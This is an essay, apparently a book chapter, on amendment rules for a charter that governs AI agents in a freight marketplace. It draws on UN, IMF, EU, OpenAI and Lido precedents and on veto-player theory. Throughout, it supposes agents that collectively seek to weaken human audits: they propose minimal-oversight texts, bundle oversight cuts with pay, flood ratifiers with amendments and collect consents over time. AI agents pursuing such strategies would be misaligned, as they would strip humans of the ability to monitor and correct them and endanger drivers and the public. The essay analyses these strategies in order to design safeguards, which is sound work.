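When Taiwan's government ratified the first amendments in August 1965, the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and Hungary protested that its ratification had no legal force. Their protest implied that a permanent member had not consented and that the Council still had 11 seats, but Schwelb (1966) observes in *The 1963/1965 Amendments to the Charter of the United Nations* that the Soviet government never drew that conclusion. Everyone wanted the larger Council, so everyone treated the ratification as valid. Eight governments repeated the protest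 over the second amendment, again without consequences. A powerful state that disliked the result could have argued for years that the Charter had never changed.

The General Assembly settled the dispute. Beijing's supporters argued that China was already a member and that the only question was which government represented it, so neither an admission nor an amendment was necessary. On 25 October 1971 the Assembly voted 76 to 35 to give the seat to the People's Republic, which ratified the third amendment less than a year later. However right the decision was, it also transferred China's veto over amendments, so the Assembly had chosen who held one of the five vetoes over its own amendments.

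When the Soviet Union dissolved, Russia took over its UN membership without a vote. On 24 December 1991, President Boris Yeltsin informed the Secretary-General that the Russian Federation would continue the Soviet membership, including the permanent seat on the Security Council, with the support of the other states in the new Commonwealth of Independent States. No government objected. The United Nations now lists the Soviet ratification of 1965 under "Russian Federation", although Article 23 still names the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics as a permanent member. The change went smoothly because no other state claimed the seat. Serbia and Montenegro tried to continue Yugoslavia's membership in the same way in 1992, but the General Assembly told them to apply as a new state.

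Firms change far more often than great powers do. If the charter requires the consent of all five freight firms and one goes bankrupt, its veto may pass to a liquidator, who might well sell the firm's consent to raise money for creditors. If nobody inherits the veto, either the protected clauses can never change again or the number of required consents drops to four. A merger matters more when the charter requires four consents out of five. A firm that buys one of the others then controls two of the five consents, which gives it an unintended veto because the remaining firms can supply only three of the four required.

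Keys add a problem that states don't have. If the marketplace records consent as a digital signature, as a charter on a blockchain would, a firm that loses its secret key still exists and may be entirely willing, but it can't consent. If someone steals the key, the thief can. Somebody must then decide which new key belongs to the firm, and if the agents decide by vote, they are in the position of the General Assembly in 1971. The previous draft of the charter put the rules on ratifiers in clause 4, which could say:

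> 4. A ratifier acts through the human officer whose name it has given to the arbitrator. Only the arbitrator may recognise a successor, an officer or a new key. If a ratifier ceases to exist without a successor, the arbitrator appoints another ratifier of the same kind. No owner may hold more than one consent.

Consents that a ratifier gave before it changed hands should stay valid, as the Soviet one did. Otherwise every takeover would reopen old amendments.

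### A veto that no clause mentions

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial trouble and weights its members' votes largely by what they pay in. Amending its founding treaty requires approval from three fifths of the members with 85% of the total votes. The United States has between 16% and 17% of the votes, so it can block any amendment alone, though the treaty doesn't name any country as a veto holder. The members almost certainly intended this, since they raised the threshold from 80% in an amendment that took effect in 1978, when the American share was slipping below 20%.

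In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a reform that doubled members' contributions, shifted more than six percentage points of the total towards fast-growing economies such as China, and made all the seats on the executive board elective. The board change was an amendment to the IMF's charter, and the other changes couldn't take effect without it. The governors hoped to finish by October 2012, but the US Congress didn't approve the reform until December 2015, and the amendment entered into force on 26 January 2016. Congress had also pressed the IMF to end an exemption that allowed it to make very large loans to countries with doubtful debts, and the IMF did so in January 2016. After the reform, the United States still had enough votes to block further amendments.

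A drafter could create such a veto without noticing. Suppose the marketplace requires the consent of firms that carry 85% of the freight, and the five firms carry 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8%. Each of the two largest can block an amendment alone. The firm with 15% can't, because the other four carry exactly 85%, but it gains a veto if its share grows to 16%. Because the agents decide who carries which load, they could then send a stubborn firm less business until it loses its veto, and this would be hard to tell from ordinary competition. Weighted consent makes some sense among states, whose shares change over decades and don't depend on how their delegates behave. In an agent marketplace, named ratifiers or equal votes are safer.

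### Who should ratify an agent charter

If ratifiers mainly defend their own position, the drafter should ask what each candidate would lose if the agents got rid of the auditors. The auditors would lose their role, so they would reliably refuse consent. But they would also refuse to let better auditors replace them.

The firms that own the agents know the business, and each has an address and officers who can sign. Whether they would defend the auditors depends mostly on who pays for the agents' mistakes. If a haulier can sue a firm each time its agent sells the same load twice, fewer audits mean more lawsuits. If the marketplace caps each firm's liability at a small deposit, the firm will mainly notice when its agents are suspended. The charter can therefore make owners better ratifiers by making them liable, though a firm may expect to close before the lawsuits arrive.

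**Affected users.** The drivers and small hauliers on the other side of the contracts have more to lose and less to gain from weak audits. But there are thousands of them with other things to do, which weakens them as ratifiers. In 2009 Facebook promised its users that a vote on its policies would bind the company if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 it held a vote on changes that included abolishing these votes. About 669,000 people voted, some 88% of them against, but 30% would have been roughly 300 million people, so Facebook made the changes. An association of drivers with an elected chair would be harder to ignore than individual drivers, although someone could then flatter or pay the chair.

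**A trust.** Trustees without a stake in the freight business would not fear suspension, and a trust deed can give them a legal duty to preserve the audits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose members own no shares in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of its shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The marketplace's trust would need terms that neither the agents nor the firms can change, and funding that neither controls.

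**A regulator.** In England and Wales, a charitable company can't change its purposes without the prior written consent of the Charity Commission, the public body that supervises charities, and a change made without it has no effect. This requirement comes from an act of Parliament, so no vote inside the charity can remove it. A private charter can name a regulator as ratifier, but it can't oblige the regulator to answer. A transport authority, for example, would probably not act on the request unless a law gave it that job.

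Regulators also bargain, as they did over the restructuring of OpenAI. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later ran its business through a subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 its board proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit, and to end the nonprofit's control of it. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charitable assets in their states. Neither had a veto in OpenAI's charter, but either could have sued, and few investors want to put billions into a company whose structure a court might undo. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

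On 28 October 2025 Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding, and OpenAI completed the restructuring. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and appoints its directors. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, and on safety questions the company's directors must put the mission before shareholders' financial interests. Some critics had wanted the attorneys general to refuse altogether. The attorneys general got concessions that OpenAI had not offered in 2024, so the threat of refusal had some effect.

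OpenAI has operated under this structure since then, but the attorneys general used their leverage on a single transaction. They have a right to advance notice of later changes, but to stop one they would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court. Notice is useful, but officials must act to stop a change, whereas a ratifier can stop it by doing nothing. An agent charter that relies on a regulator should require the regulator's consent to every protected amendment.

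In **a public vote**, the voters are hard to bribe, and neither the agents nor the firms can dismiss them. But they have to understand the question, as the New South Wales voters who kept their upper house presumably did. A public vote would suit the charter of a system that governs people generally, such as AI agents that allocate housing or police patrols in a city. It would be less suitable for the audit rules of a freight exchange, because few people will read up on them, and those who do will mostly work in freight.

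The marketplace would do best with ratifiers who dislike different amendments. The firms and a drivers' association are a reasonable pair. The firms would resist an amendment that lets auditors suspend agents on a rumour, and the drivers would resist one that hardly lets auditors suspend any. If the drivers have no association, a trust could replace them, though it would know less about the business. A second ratifier whose interests match the firms', such as a consultancy their insurer favours, would add some delay but very little protection.

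## Setting the number of consents, the deadline and the effect of silence

Suppose the marketplace makes its five firms and a drivers' association the ratifiers. The charter must still specify how many of the six must consent, how long they have, and what happens if one never answers. The European Union has the strictest possible rule on numbers, since every member state must consent to a treaty change.

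### How the EU amends its treaties

Article 48 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* sets out an ordinary procedure for large changes. A member government, the European Parliament or the Commission (the EU's executive) proposes an amendment. The European Council, made up of the heads of state or government, decides by simple majority whether to have it examined. A convention of national and European politicians then agrees a recommendation by consensus, though for a minor change the leaders can skip the convention with the Parliament's consent. A conference of governments settles the text "by common accord", so any one government can block it, and every state must then ratify it.

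If, two years after signature, four fifths of the states (22 of 27) have ratified and others are having difficulty doing so, the matter goes back to the European Council. The leaders must then discuss it, but the article gives them no power to go ahead without the states that have not ratified.

A simplified procedure covers changes to the EU's internal policies, such as the single market. The European Council adopts the change unanimously without a convention or a conference, but every state must still approve it at home, and the change can't give the EU new powers. In March 2011 the European Council used this procedure to add two sentences that let the euro countries set up a permanent bailout fund. The two sentences came into force in May 2013.

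The third route is the passerelle clause, which lets the EU switch a policy area from unanimity to a qualified majority, meaning 55% of the states with 65% of the population. The European Council must agree to the switch unanimously, and the European Parliament must consent by a majority of all its members. Any national parliament can stop the switch by objecting within six months, and if none does, it can go ahead. The clause doesn't cover military or defence decisions. According to the German public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk, the EU had never used it by May 2026.

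EUR-Lex's *Revision of EU treaties* confirms that the member states must agree unanimously, whichever revision procedure the EU uses. *The treaty amendment procedures and the relationship between article 31(3) TEU* counts two ordinary revisions after the current rules took effect in 2009, and predicts that ratification will become harder as the EU grows. Both revisions were small. One added seats to the European Parliament, and the other gave legal form to promises made to Ireland.

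### What one state's consent involves

Each state ratifies under its own constitution, and most leave it to parliament. Germany needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers if a treaty alters the substance of its constitution, the Basic Law. In Belgium, the regional and community parliaments must also agree. Denmark needs either a five-sixths majority in parliament or a referendum to hand powers to the EU. In France, the president can choose between a referendum and a vote in parliament.

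In 1987 the economist Raymond Crotty persuaded Ireland's Supreme Court that the government couldn't ratify the Single European Act, a treaty that extended the European Community's powers, without amending the constitution. Irish voters decide every constitutional amendment, so they have voted on all the major EU treaties since.

Courts can also hold up a ratification that parliament has already approved. On 30 June 2009 Germany's Constitutional Court found the Lisbon Treaty compatible with the Basic Law, but barred the government from completing ratification until parliament had given itself a stronger say in later EU decisions, including use of the passerelle. Germany finished that September. The Czech president, Václav Klaus, waited for his country's Constitutional Court to rule and demanded an exemption from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He signed on 3 November, only after the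 other leaders had promised him the exemption.

The 27 consents therefore depend on far more than 27 veto players. The marketplace's clause 4 avoids this by naming one human officer to sign for each ratifier, although a firm's bank may still have a say that no one has told the arbitrator about.

### From Nice to Lisbon

Between 2001 and 2009, voters in three countries rejected a treaty that their governments had signed.

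| Date | Country | Treaty | Yes | No | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 June 2001 | Ireland | Nice | 46.1% | 53.9% | 35% |
| 19 October 2002 | Ireland | Nice | 62.9% | 37.1% | 49% |
| 29 May 2005 | France | Constitution for Europe | 45.3% | 54.7% | 69% |
| 1 June 2005 | Netherlands | Constitution for Europe | 38.5% | 61.5% | 63% |
| 12 June 2008 | Ireland | Lisbon | 46.6% | 53.4% | 53% |
| 2 October 2009 | Ireland | Lisbon | 67.1% | 32.9% | 59% |

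The Treaty of Nice changed the voting rules so that the EU could admit new members. Ireland was the only state to hold a referendum on it, and voters rejected it. The other governments refused to reopen the text, but in June 2002 they accepted an Irish declaration that the treaty did not affect the country's military neutrality. The Irish government also added a ban on joining an EU common defence without another referendum. The second vote succeeded mainly because more people turned out. The No vote rose by about 5,000 to 535,000, while the Yes vote doubled to 906,000.

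France and the Netherlands did not hold a second referendum on the EU constitution. The two founding members had rejected it three days apart, and Britain soon shelved its own referendum. EU leaders dropped the word "constitution" and put most of the content into the Lisbon Treaty, which the French and Dutch parliaments approved in 2008 without referendums.

That left Ireland as the only country to hold a referendum on Lisbon, and voters rejected it. This time the concessions were larger. The treaty would have cut the Commission's membership to two thirds of the number of member states, but in December 2008 the leaders agreed that each state would keep its commissioner. In June 2009 they added legal guarantees on taxation, abortion and neutrality. The No vote fell by about 268,000 in the second referendum, so many people had changed their minds, though the financial crisis between the two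 votes had probably made EU membership look safer. Lisbon took effect on 1 December 2009.

The rule gave Ireland and France identical vetoes, but they worked differently in practice. Ireland, a small country refusing alone, got some concessions and a second vote. France and the Netherlands, two founding members refusing together, ended the treaty under its original name. A drafter can expect a similar difference in the marketplace. If four firms and the drivers have signed, the fifth firm will come under heavy pressure to sign.

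Irish voters in 2009 were deciding on a better offer than they had in 2008, so it seems too harsh to call the Irish second votes a swindle. But nobody holds a second vote after a Yes, so a rule that lets proposers keep asking makes change more likely over time, however strict the rule looks for any single vote.

### The arithmetic of unanimity

If each of n ratifiers consents independently with probability p, the chance that all of them consent is pⁿ. The table gives this chance for five ratifiers, for the EU's 27 members, and for the 31 it would have if Montenegro, Albania, Moldova and Ukraine joined.

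| Each consents with probability | 5 ratifiers | 27 ratifiers | 31 ratifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 90% | 58% | 53% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 25% | 20% |

Even 27 ratifiers who each approve 98% of the amendments they see will together reject about two in five. Adding four members raises the rejection rate by another five points, and a small drop in each member's willingness to approve raises it much more.

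Ratifiers don't decide independently, though. Governments negotiate a text together before signing it, and they drop whatever they expect a parliament to reject. The same text is also often popular or unpopular in many states at once. Suppose all 27 states consent to four amendments in five, and each independently consents to the remaining fifth with probability 0.9. Each state still approves 98% overall, but the chance that all 27 consent is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9²⁷, or about 81%, compared with 58% if their decisions were fully independent. If the states always decided alike, it would be 98%.

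The formula therefore usually makes an amendment look harder to pass than it is. It can also make one look easier to pass when a concession to one ratifier annoys another, as cheaper suspensions might please the firms and alarm the drivers. Five of the six big treaties signed between 1986 and 2007 eventually came into force, three of them after a lost referendum. This is consistent with consents being mostly positively correlated and refusals often being temporary.

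The same formula exaggerates how well a long list of ratifiers protects an oversight clause from harmful amendments. Suppose each of the five firms has a one-half chance of signing an amendment that removes the auditors. If they decide independently, all five sign about 3% of the time. If they always make the same decision, all five sign 50% of the time, and requiring 50 such firms would give no more protection.

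Suppose each of the marketplace's six ratifiers approves a useful amendment with probability 0.9, independently. Requiring all six consents would pass 53% of useful amendments, while requiring four of the five firms plus the drivers' association would pass 83%. Suppose also that each firm would sign an amendment that guts the audits with probability 0.5, and the drivers with probability 0.1. If the firms decide independently, that amendment would pass 0.3% of the time under the stricter rule and 1.9% under the looser one. If the firms think alike, it would pass 5% of the time under both. Most of the protection comes from the drivers' consent and the fifth firm's adds little, which supports requiring four firms plus the drivers.

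These probabilities are invented, and a real drafter won't know the true ones. The ranking holds over a wide range of values as long as the drivers judge differently from the firms.

### The veto over ending vetoes

EU foreign policy also requires unanimity, and in 2026 a large group of governments tried to change that. One reason was that Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister until he lost power in April, had blocked a €90 billion loan to Ukraine early in the year. EU leaders had already approved the loan, and he blocked it over an unrelated dispute about an oil pipeline, according to Mediafax's *Adio, Veto! România și alte 10 state vor o revoluție*.

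Germany's foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, wanted majority decisions. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes*, Germany, France, Spain, the Netherlands, Romania and six other states wrote to the EU's foreign policy chief in September 2026, asking her to explore greater use of majority voting. They warned that a consensus culture that prevents action would leave the EU with "legitimacy but no strength". They also wanted governments to abstain more often instead of blocking, and to stop tying foreign policy to unrelated disputes.

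In May, Deutschlandfunk reported that Malta, Greece, Cyprus and France opposed ending unanimity. The September letter called only for exploration, which may be why France signed it. No Baltic state signed. Small states regard the veto as a last defence against larger ones. Belgium signed, although its prime minister, Bart De Wever, reminded the Germans that a majority might one day outvote them and the Dutch on joint European debt.

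On 6 October the Commission proposed using the passerelle for sanctions, tax fraud and energy taxation. Interfax-Ukraine's *European Commission proposes majority voting in EU on sanctions, opening of negotiation* reports that a qualified majority would also be enough to open negotiation chapters with candidate countries and for other interim steps. Accession treaties would still need unanimous ratification. The package also raised the idea of having fewer commissioners, which Irish voters had forced the EU to drop in 2008. Diplomats doubted that national governments would agree, according to Euronews' *EU Commission throws down the gauntlet on reforming the bloc* (2026). At their summit on 15 October, the leaders only took note of the Commission's paper and asked ministers to examine it, according to Deschide.md's *Consiliul European cere reforme pentru extinderea UE și pregătirea instituțiilor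 europene*.

None of this requires a treaty change, but the passerelle needs every government's agreement, including governments that want to keep their veto. For this reason, an analysis on the legal-news site Mondaq calls giving up the foreign policy veto the least feasible of the Commission's requests. It also notes that states made a similar change when they moved several policy areas to majority voting around the enlargements of 2004 and 2007. A veto holder can agree to give up its veto, but usually only in a deal that gives it something else.

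This is a nuisance for the EU, but an oversight clause needs it, because the agents could carry out the two-step repeal if they could use a passerelle alone. The simplest course is to leave the passerelle out of the marketplace's charter.

Croatia's behaviour that autumn is a better argument for the Commission's side. It had already pressed for changes to the October summit's text on Montenegro, and from 23 November it blocked the closing of three negotiated chapters. Its demands, listed in Radio Nacional's *Zgjerimi i BE*, include compensation for prisoners held in Montenegrin camps in the 1990s and about €2.4 billion for property of the former Yugoslav army. Croatia can do this because dozens of intermediate steps require unanimity, as does the final treaty, and each step gives it another chance to make demands. A charter should require its ratifiers' consent once per amendment, after adoption.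 Ratifiers can comment on drafts, but if they also had to approve each reading, the marketplace would need their consent several times for the same protection.

The European Commission wanted to be able to suspend a new member's voting rights for serious backsliding during its first 15 years, without the unanimity required to suspend an existing member's. By mid-November the member states were moving towards ten years, starting with Montenegro, according to Euronews' *Montenegro faces 10-year probation period after joining EU* (2026). Montenegro has no say in these terms and must accept them or stay out of the EU, according to Vesti.bg's *ЕС затяга правилата за новите членки*.

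It is much easier to attach conditions to a veto before anyone holds it. From its first day, the marketplace's charter can list the acts that would make a ratifier lose its veto, such as taking money for its signature. The arbitrator should decide whether a ratifier has done any of them.

### When silence means yes

After the Second World War, the United States, Britain and France let West Germany govern itself under an Occupation Statute, which took effect in September 1949. Under one paragraph of the statute, an amendment to the Basic Law, West Germany's constitution, needed their express approval, so their silence blocked it. The same paragraph let any other federal or regional law take effect 21 days after the occupation authorities officially received it, unless they disapproved it first.

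The three High Commissioners who ran the occupation had to approve an amendment to the Basic Law unanimously, whereas they decided most other matters by majority. They could reject an ordinary law only on limited grounds, such as a conflict with the Basic Law or a grave threat to the purposes of the occupation. Limiting the grounds made sense given the workload, since the first Bundestag, West Germany's parliament, passed over 500 laws in four years and amended the Basic Law three times. If every law had needed a signature, the High Commission would have become a second legislature. The occupation statute lapsed when the occupation ended in May 1955.

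Lido, a service on the Ethereum blockchain, has used tacit consent for all its decisions since mid-2025. Its users deposit ether, the network's currency, and Lido stakes it, locking it up to help run the network in return for rewards. Holders of a separate token, LDO, vote on changes to the service. The depositors, known as stakers, don't get a vote, but a bad change could cost them their money, so a system called dual governance lets them object.

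When LDO holders adopt a decision for Lido, it normally takes effect after a few days. Stakers can object by locking their staking tokens in a special contract. Once they have locked 1% of all staked ether, every pending decision waits at least five more days, and the delay grows with the share locked, up to 45 days at 10%. If objectors still have 10% locked after 45 days, Lido freezes its decisions until they have withdrawn their ether.

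The stakers can therefore delay a change and leave before it reaches them, but they can't block it forever. If nobody acts, the change goes through. Reaching the 1% threshold also took roughly 90,000 ether in mid-2025, worth over 200 million dollars. Most stakers will rely on a few large holders to read the proposals.

Lido's default suits Lido because its stakers mostly risk money, which they can withdraw. If the agents dispatch lorries whose drivers haven't rested, and no auditor may look at the logs, this endangers people who can't avoid the road, some of whom have never heard of the marketplace. Their protection can't depend on somebody noticing an amendment in time.

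Agents also write faster than people read. Suppose the charter treated 21 days of silence as consent, and the agents adopted 200 amendments on 20 December, some of which loosened the audits, perhaps by accident. All 200 would take effect on 10 January unless the six ratifiers had read them over the holidays and objected. Changes to an oversight clause therefore need express consent, with silence counting as refusal.

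Under this rule, a ratifier that never opens its mail can block a harmless correction to the definition of a log, so the marketplace will lose some good amendments. If ratifiers were removed for missing three deadlines, agents could get rid of one by sending it more than it can read. It would be better to pay ratifiers for answering, whatever the answer is, and to have the arbitrator telephone those that haven't replied.

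Tacit consent is appropriate in the marketplace's charter for amendments that the arbitrator has classified as needing no outside consent. These could take effect after 21 days, giving ratifiers time to challenge the classification. A challenge should only require the arbitrator to rule again and give reasons, because otherwise every firm would have a veto over the code for refrigerated loads. Amendments that tighten oversight for all agents alike don't need to wait.

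Two details of the Occupation Statute are worth copying. The 21 days ran from official receipt, which for the marketplace should mean the moment a named person confirms the text has arrived. The authorities could also disapprove a law provisionally, which stopped it while they decided. Neither detail helps if 200 amendments arrive at once, so the charter should also limit the queue to, say, ten.

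The opposite default is reverse qualified majority voting, under which a proposal stands unless a qualified majority votes against it. Institut für Europäische Politik's *A Europe that acts* (2026) mentions that this rule has entered some EU accession talks. The method would suit the auditors' own decisions. If firms could overturn an auditor's suspension of an agent only by a vote of four out of five, inaction would leave the agent suspended.

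### Deadlines

The effect of a deadline depends on whether silence counts as consent. If it does, the amendment passes unless ratifiers object before the deadline, so a longer deadline protects oversight, and agents will want a short one. If silence counts as refusal, the amendment fails unless its supporters gather the consents in time, as happened to Guyana's anti-discrimination amendment after six months. A longer deadline then weakens oversight by giving supporters more time.

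Setting no deadline is risky even when consent must be express. In 1789 the US Congress sent the states an amendment on its members' pay, with no time limit. It became the Twenty-seventh Amendment in 1992, when enough states had ratified it, some of them two centuries apart. That did no harm, but an amendment removing the auditors could pass the same way, without enough ratifiers ever supporting it at the same time.

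Suppose the charter requires all six consents, and each year each ratifier independently has a one in five chance of being willing to give up the audits, perhaps because it has a new manager or a cash crisis. The chance that all six are willing in the same year is 0.2⁶, about 1 in 16,000. If consents never expire, however, the agents can collect them one at a time. Over ten years, each ratifier is willing at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, so the agents have a 51% chance of collecting all six.

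Consents should therefore lapse when the amendment does. Ninety days is probably enough for a firm's board to meet and an association to consult its members. The EU's two-year referral would be a poor model for agents, because nothing lapses when the two years end.

### Asking again

A refusal gives little protection if the agents can resubmit the amendment the next day. Suppose a harmful amendment has a 5% chance of passing each time, because a ratifier misreads it or is short of money that week. If the agents submit it weekly, the chance that it passes within a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. If they may submit it only once a year, the chance over ten years is still 40%, which is uncomfortably high. A waiting period therefore helps but can't replace ratifiers who refuse reliably. The calculation assumes that the chance stays at 5% regardless of earlier refusals, so it overstates the danger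 with a ratifier that refuses on principle and understates it with one that gets tired.

Some constitutions require a wait before the same question can be put again. In Brazil, Congress can't take up a rejected constitutional amendment again in the same annual session. In Northern Ireland, the government must wait at least seven years after one referendum on leaving the United Kingdom before it holds another. Both rules need somebody to judge whether the question is the same one. In the marketplace, the arbitrator should judge this by comparing what the amendments do, since agents can keep rewording a text.

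A waiting period can also block an improved proposal, and the Irish guarantees of 2009 were an improvement. The ratifiers should therefore be able to shorten it, but only if they ask for the new text themselves. Agents who fix the problem that made the drivers refuse can then get an answer within weeks, while agents who hope the drivers will give in have to wait. The marketplace could add this to clause 4:

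> An amendment that needs outside consent takes effect once the drivers' association and at least four fifths of the firms have consented in writing. Silence counts as refusal. If the consents are incomplete 90 days after the last ratifier confirms receipt, the amendment and any consents already given lapse. For the next twelve months, the agents may not adopt another amendment with substantially the same effect unless every ratifier that withheld consent requests the new amendment in writing.

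The 90 days start when the last ratifier confirms receipt, so that nobody can shorten one ratifier's time by delivering the text late. A ratifier that refuses to confirm receipt could therefore keep the amendment pending indefinitely. This is harmless as long as silence counts as refusal, except that earlier consents would remain in force. The arbitrator should be able to confirm receipt on the ratifier's behalf after a week.

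## Checking whether the veto holds against an agent majority

Clause 4 now names the ratifiers, the number of consents and the deadline, but whether the oversight clause survives also depends on what the agents and the ratifiers want. A drafter can check this on paper using the theory of veto players developed by the political scientist George Tsebelis. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) places the parties and the possible rules on a scale or a map, and assumes that each party prefers whichever outcome is nearer to its own ideal.

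### A scale of oversight

This example scores human oversight of the freight marketplace from 0 to 10. At 0, nobody can read a log or stop an agent, and at 10, a human auditor approves every contract before an agent signs it. The current clause, which lets auditors read all the logs and suspend any agent, scores 6. The agents all want 3, where auditors get a weekly summary and may ask a firm to suspend its agent. For simplicity, the only ratifier for now is the drivers' association, which wants 7. That would add advance checks on dangerous loads to the current clause.

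The agents prefer anything between 0 and 6 to the present clause, because 0 and 6 are equally far from 3. The drivers prefer anything between 6 and 8. These ranges don't overlap, so the win set is empty and the clause is locked, because each group would block any change the other prefers.

A party with ideal *h* prefers a new text *x* to the status quo *s* whenever *x* lies between *s* and 2*h* − *s*, the point equally far from *h* on the other side. The win set is the overlap of these ranges for all parties that must agree.

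Any clause between 3 and 7 is locked in the same way, because the agents resist every move up and the drivers resist every move down. This interval is the core. In *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, a chapter of his 2025 book on amendments, Tsebelis defines the core as the provisions that nobody can amend, given the amendment rule and the preferences of those involved. Lawyers often use the word for clauses that a constitution forbids anyone to amend. Tsebelis's core is less secure, because it can shrink even when the charter's text stays the same.

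A voting body can have a core of its own. Tsebelis gives the example of seven legislators with ideals at 1 through 7. If an amendment needs five votes, the core runs from 3 to 5, because at least three legislators will oppose any move from a point in that range. If it needs six votes, the core runs from 2 to 6. For the marketplace's 100 agents and threshold of 70, the core runs from the ideal of the 31st agent to that of the 70th, counting up from the agent that wants the least oversight. If the agents' ideals were spread evenly over the scale, the core would run from roughly 3 to 7, and the agents' disagreements would protect the clause about as well as the drivers do. But if all 100 agents want 3, their core is a single point, and only the drivers keep the clause at 6.

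### When the agents write the text

Now suppose the drafters were more cautious and set the clause at 9, so that auditors approve most contracts in advance. Loads wait for approval and drivers sit unpaid in lay-bys, so their association would prefer 7. The agents still want 3. The drivers and the agents would both accept anything from 5 to 9, so that range is the win set.

The drivers might hope for 7, but they can only accept or refuse the amendment the agents write. The agents propose 5.1, and the drivers sign because it is slightly closer to what they want than 9.

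Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out this result for local public spending. In their model, a school superintendent or highway department that wants to spend as much as possible proposes a budget, and voters can only approve it or keep the status quo. The worse the status quo, the larger the budget voters will approve. In their example, a department wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a new one voters will approve, although the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the old one's condition.

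The 1978 article also proposes a way to test this but reports no result. In Oregon, the budget that a school district could set without a vote depended on its spending in 1916 and had grown by 6% a year since then. Districts that spent little in 1916 should therefore spend more today, because their voters face a worse fallback.

In the marketplace, the agents use the same advantage to push oversight down.

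| Clause at the start | Drivers would accept | Agents propose |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 to 8 | nothing that would pass |
| 8 | 6 to 8 | just above 6 |
| 9 | 5 to 9 | just above 5 |
| 10 | 4 to 10 | just above 4 |

The strictest charter in the table ends up with the weakest oversight, so a drafter who wants strong oversight should choose a level that the ratifiers will defend, even if a stricter one is available at the start.

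The model simplifies in ways that favour the agents. It covers a single vote, whereas real drivers might refuse 5.1 in the hope of a better offer. It also assumes that the proposer knows exactly what the voters will accept. Agents that had to guess the drivers' limit would probably leave a margin and propose 5.5 or 6, but agents that handle the drivers' bookings and complaints all day may guess quite well.

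Romer and Rosenthal's result also counts against expiry dates. Zero-base budgeting was meant to eliminate wasteful programmes by ending a programme's funding unless the legislature renews it. Romer and Rosenthal warn that it can strengthen the agency that writes the proposal, because legislators will accept an inflated budget rather than lose the programme. For the same reason, most voters may be better off if an agency can raise some money without asking them, since a no vote would then not cut its funding to zero.

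An oversight clause that lapses after five years unless the parties renew it has the same weakness. The expiry date forces a review, but it also leaves the drivers to choose between the agents' text and no oversight at all. The agents propose 3, and the drivers sign because 3 is nearer than 0 to their preferred 7. An audit budget that needs a fresh vote each year creates the same choice on a smaller scale. The oversight clause should therefore have no expiry date, and the auditors' funding should continue under the old formula when the agents fail to adopt a new one.

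### A right to propose

With the clause at 9, the drivers would get almost two more points of oversight if they could write the text themselves. They would propose 7, and the agents would accept because 7 is closer than 9 to the agents' preferred level of 3.

The drivers' right to propose amendments has no effect when the clause is locked. At 6, the drivers could propose 7, but the agents would vote it down. Tsebelis (2002) argues in *Veto Players* that the agenda setter matters less as the win set gets smaller, and not at all when no change is possible. The right is safe to grant because it doesn't make a locked clause easier to change.

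Tsebelis finds the same weakness in the US president's veto. Congress writes the bill and the president can only sign it or send it back, so Congress usually has more power over legislation, however much attention the president gets. His example is Bill Clinton's health plan, which collapsed because congressional committees wanted so many contradictory changes to the president's draft.

In the marketplace, the drivers could have the right to return an amendment with changes, which the agents would have to vote on as written. Returning an amendment has to cancel the original. Otherwise the agents would vote down the drivers' 7 and then ask for an answer on their own 5.1, leaving the drivers to accept or reject 5.1 as before.

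### One subject per amendment

The lock at 6 depends on the agents and drivers voting on oversight alone. Suppose the same amendment also changes the drivers' waiting-time pay, which is now 2 on its own scale from 0 to 10. The drivers want 8, while the agents, whose firms pay it, want to keep it at 2. If both sides care equally about pay and oversight, we can map the outcomes with oversight on one axis and pay on the other, and each side prefers outcomes closer to its ideal point.

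The present rules are at (6, 2). The drivers' ideal is at (7, 8), which is √(1² + 6²) ≈ 6.1 away, and the agents' ideal is at (3, 2), which is 3 away. The agents propose to cut oversight to 4 and raise pay to 4. This would leave the drivers √(3² + 4²) = 5 away from their ideal and the agents √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2 away from theirs. Both sides are better off, so the package passes.

Neither half would pass on its own, because the drivers would refuse the cut in oversight and the agents would refuse the rise in pay. The agents could offer less, since the drivers would still accept oversight at 3.7 and pay at 3. The clause that nobody could amend has lost more than two points in exchange for a small pay rise for the drivers.

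The usual remedy is to allow only one subject per amendment, as many US state constitutions do for ordinary bills. Another remedy is the line-item veto, which would let a president strike out part of a bill and sign the rest. Tsebelis notes that US presidents keep asking for one. Congress granted it in 1996, but the Supreme Court struck it down two years later.

A one-subject rule also blocks some useful deals. A drivers' association might reasonably accept slightly slower suspensions in return for access to private messages between agents. Both powers belong to the oversight clause, so the rule should allow this trade while keeping pay out of it. These sentences could join clause 4:

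> An amendment that needs outside consent may change only one clause, unless the arbitrator finds that the changes cannot work separately. The drivers' association may return the amendment once with its own changes, which counts as refusing the original. The agents then vote on the returned text without altering it. The returned text is exempt from the waiting period but needs the same consents as any other amendment.

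The rule covers only the amendment's text, so the amendment still has one subject even if a firm privately offers the association's chair a well-paid job. Tsebelis's theory doesn't cover this case either, since he explicitly excludes players who accept a worse outcome because they were paid to.

### Ratifiers who change their minds

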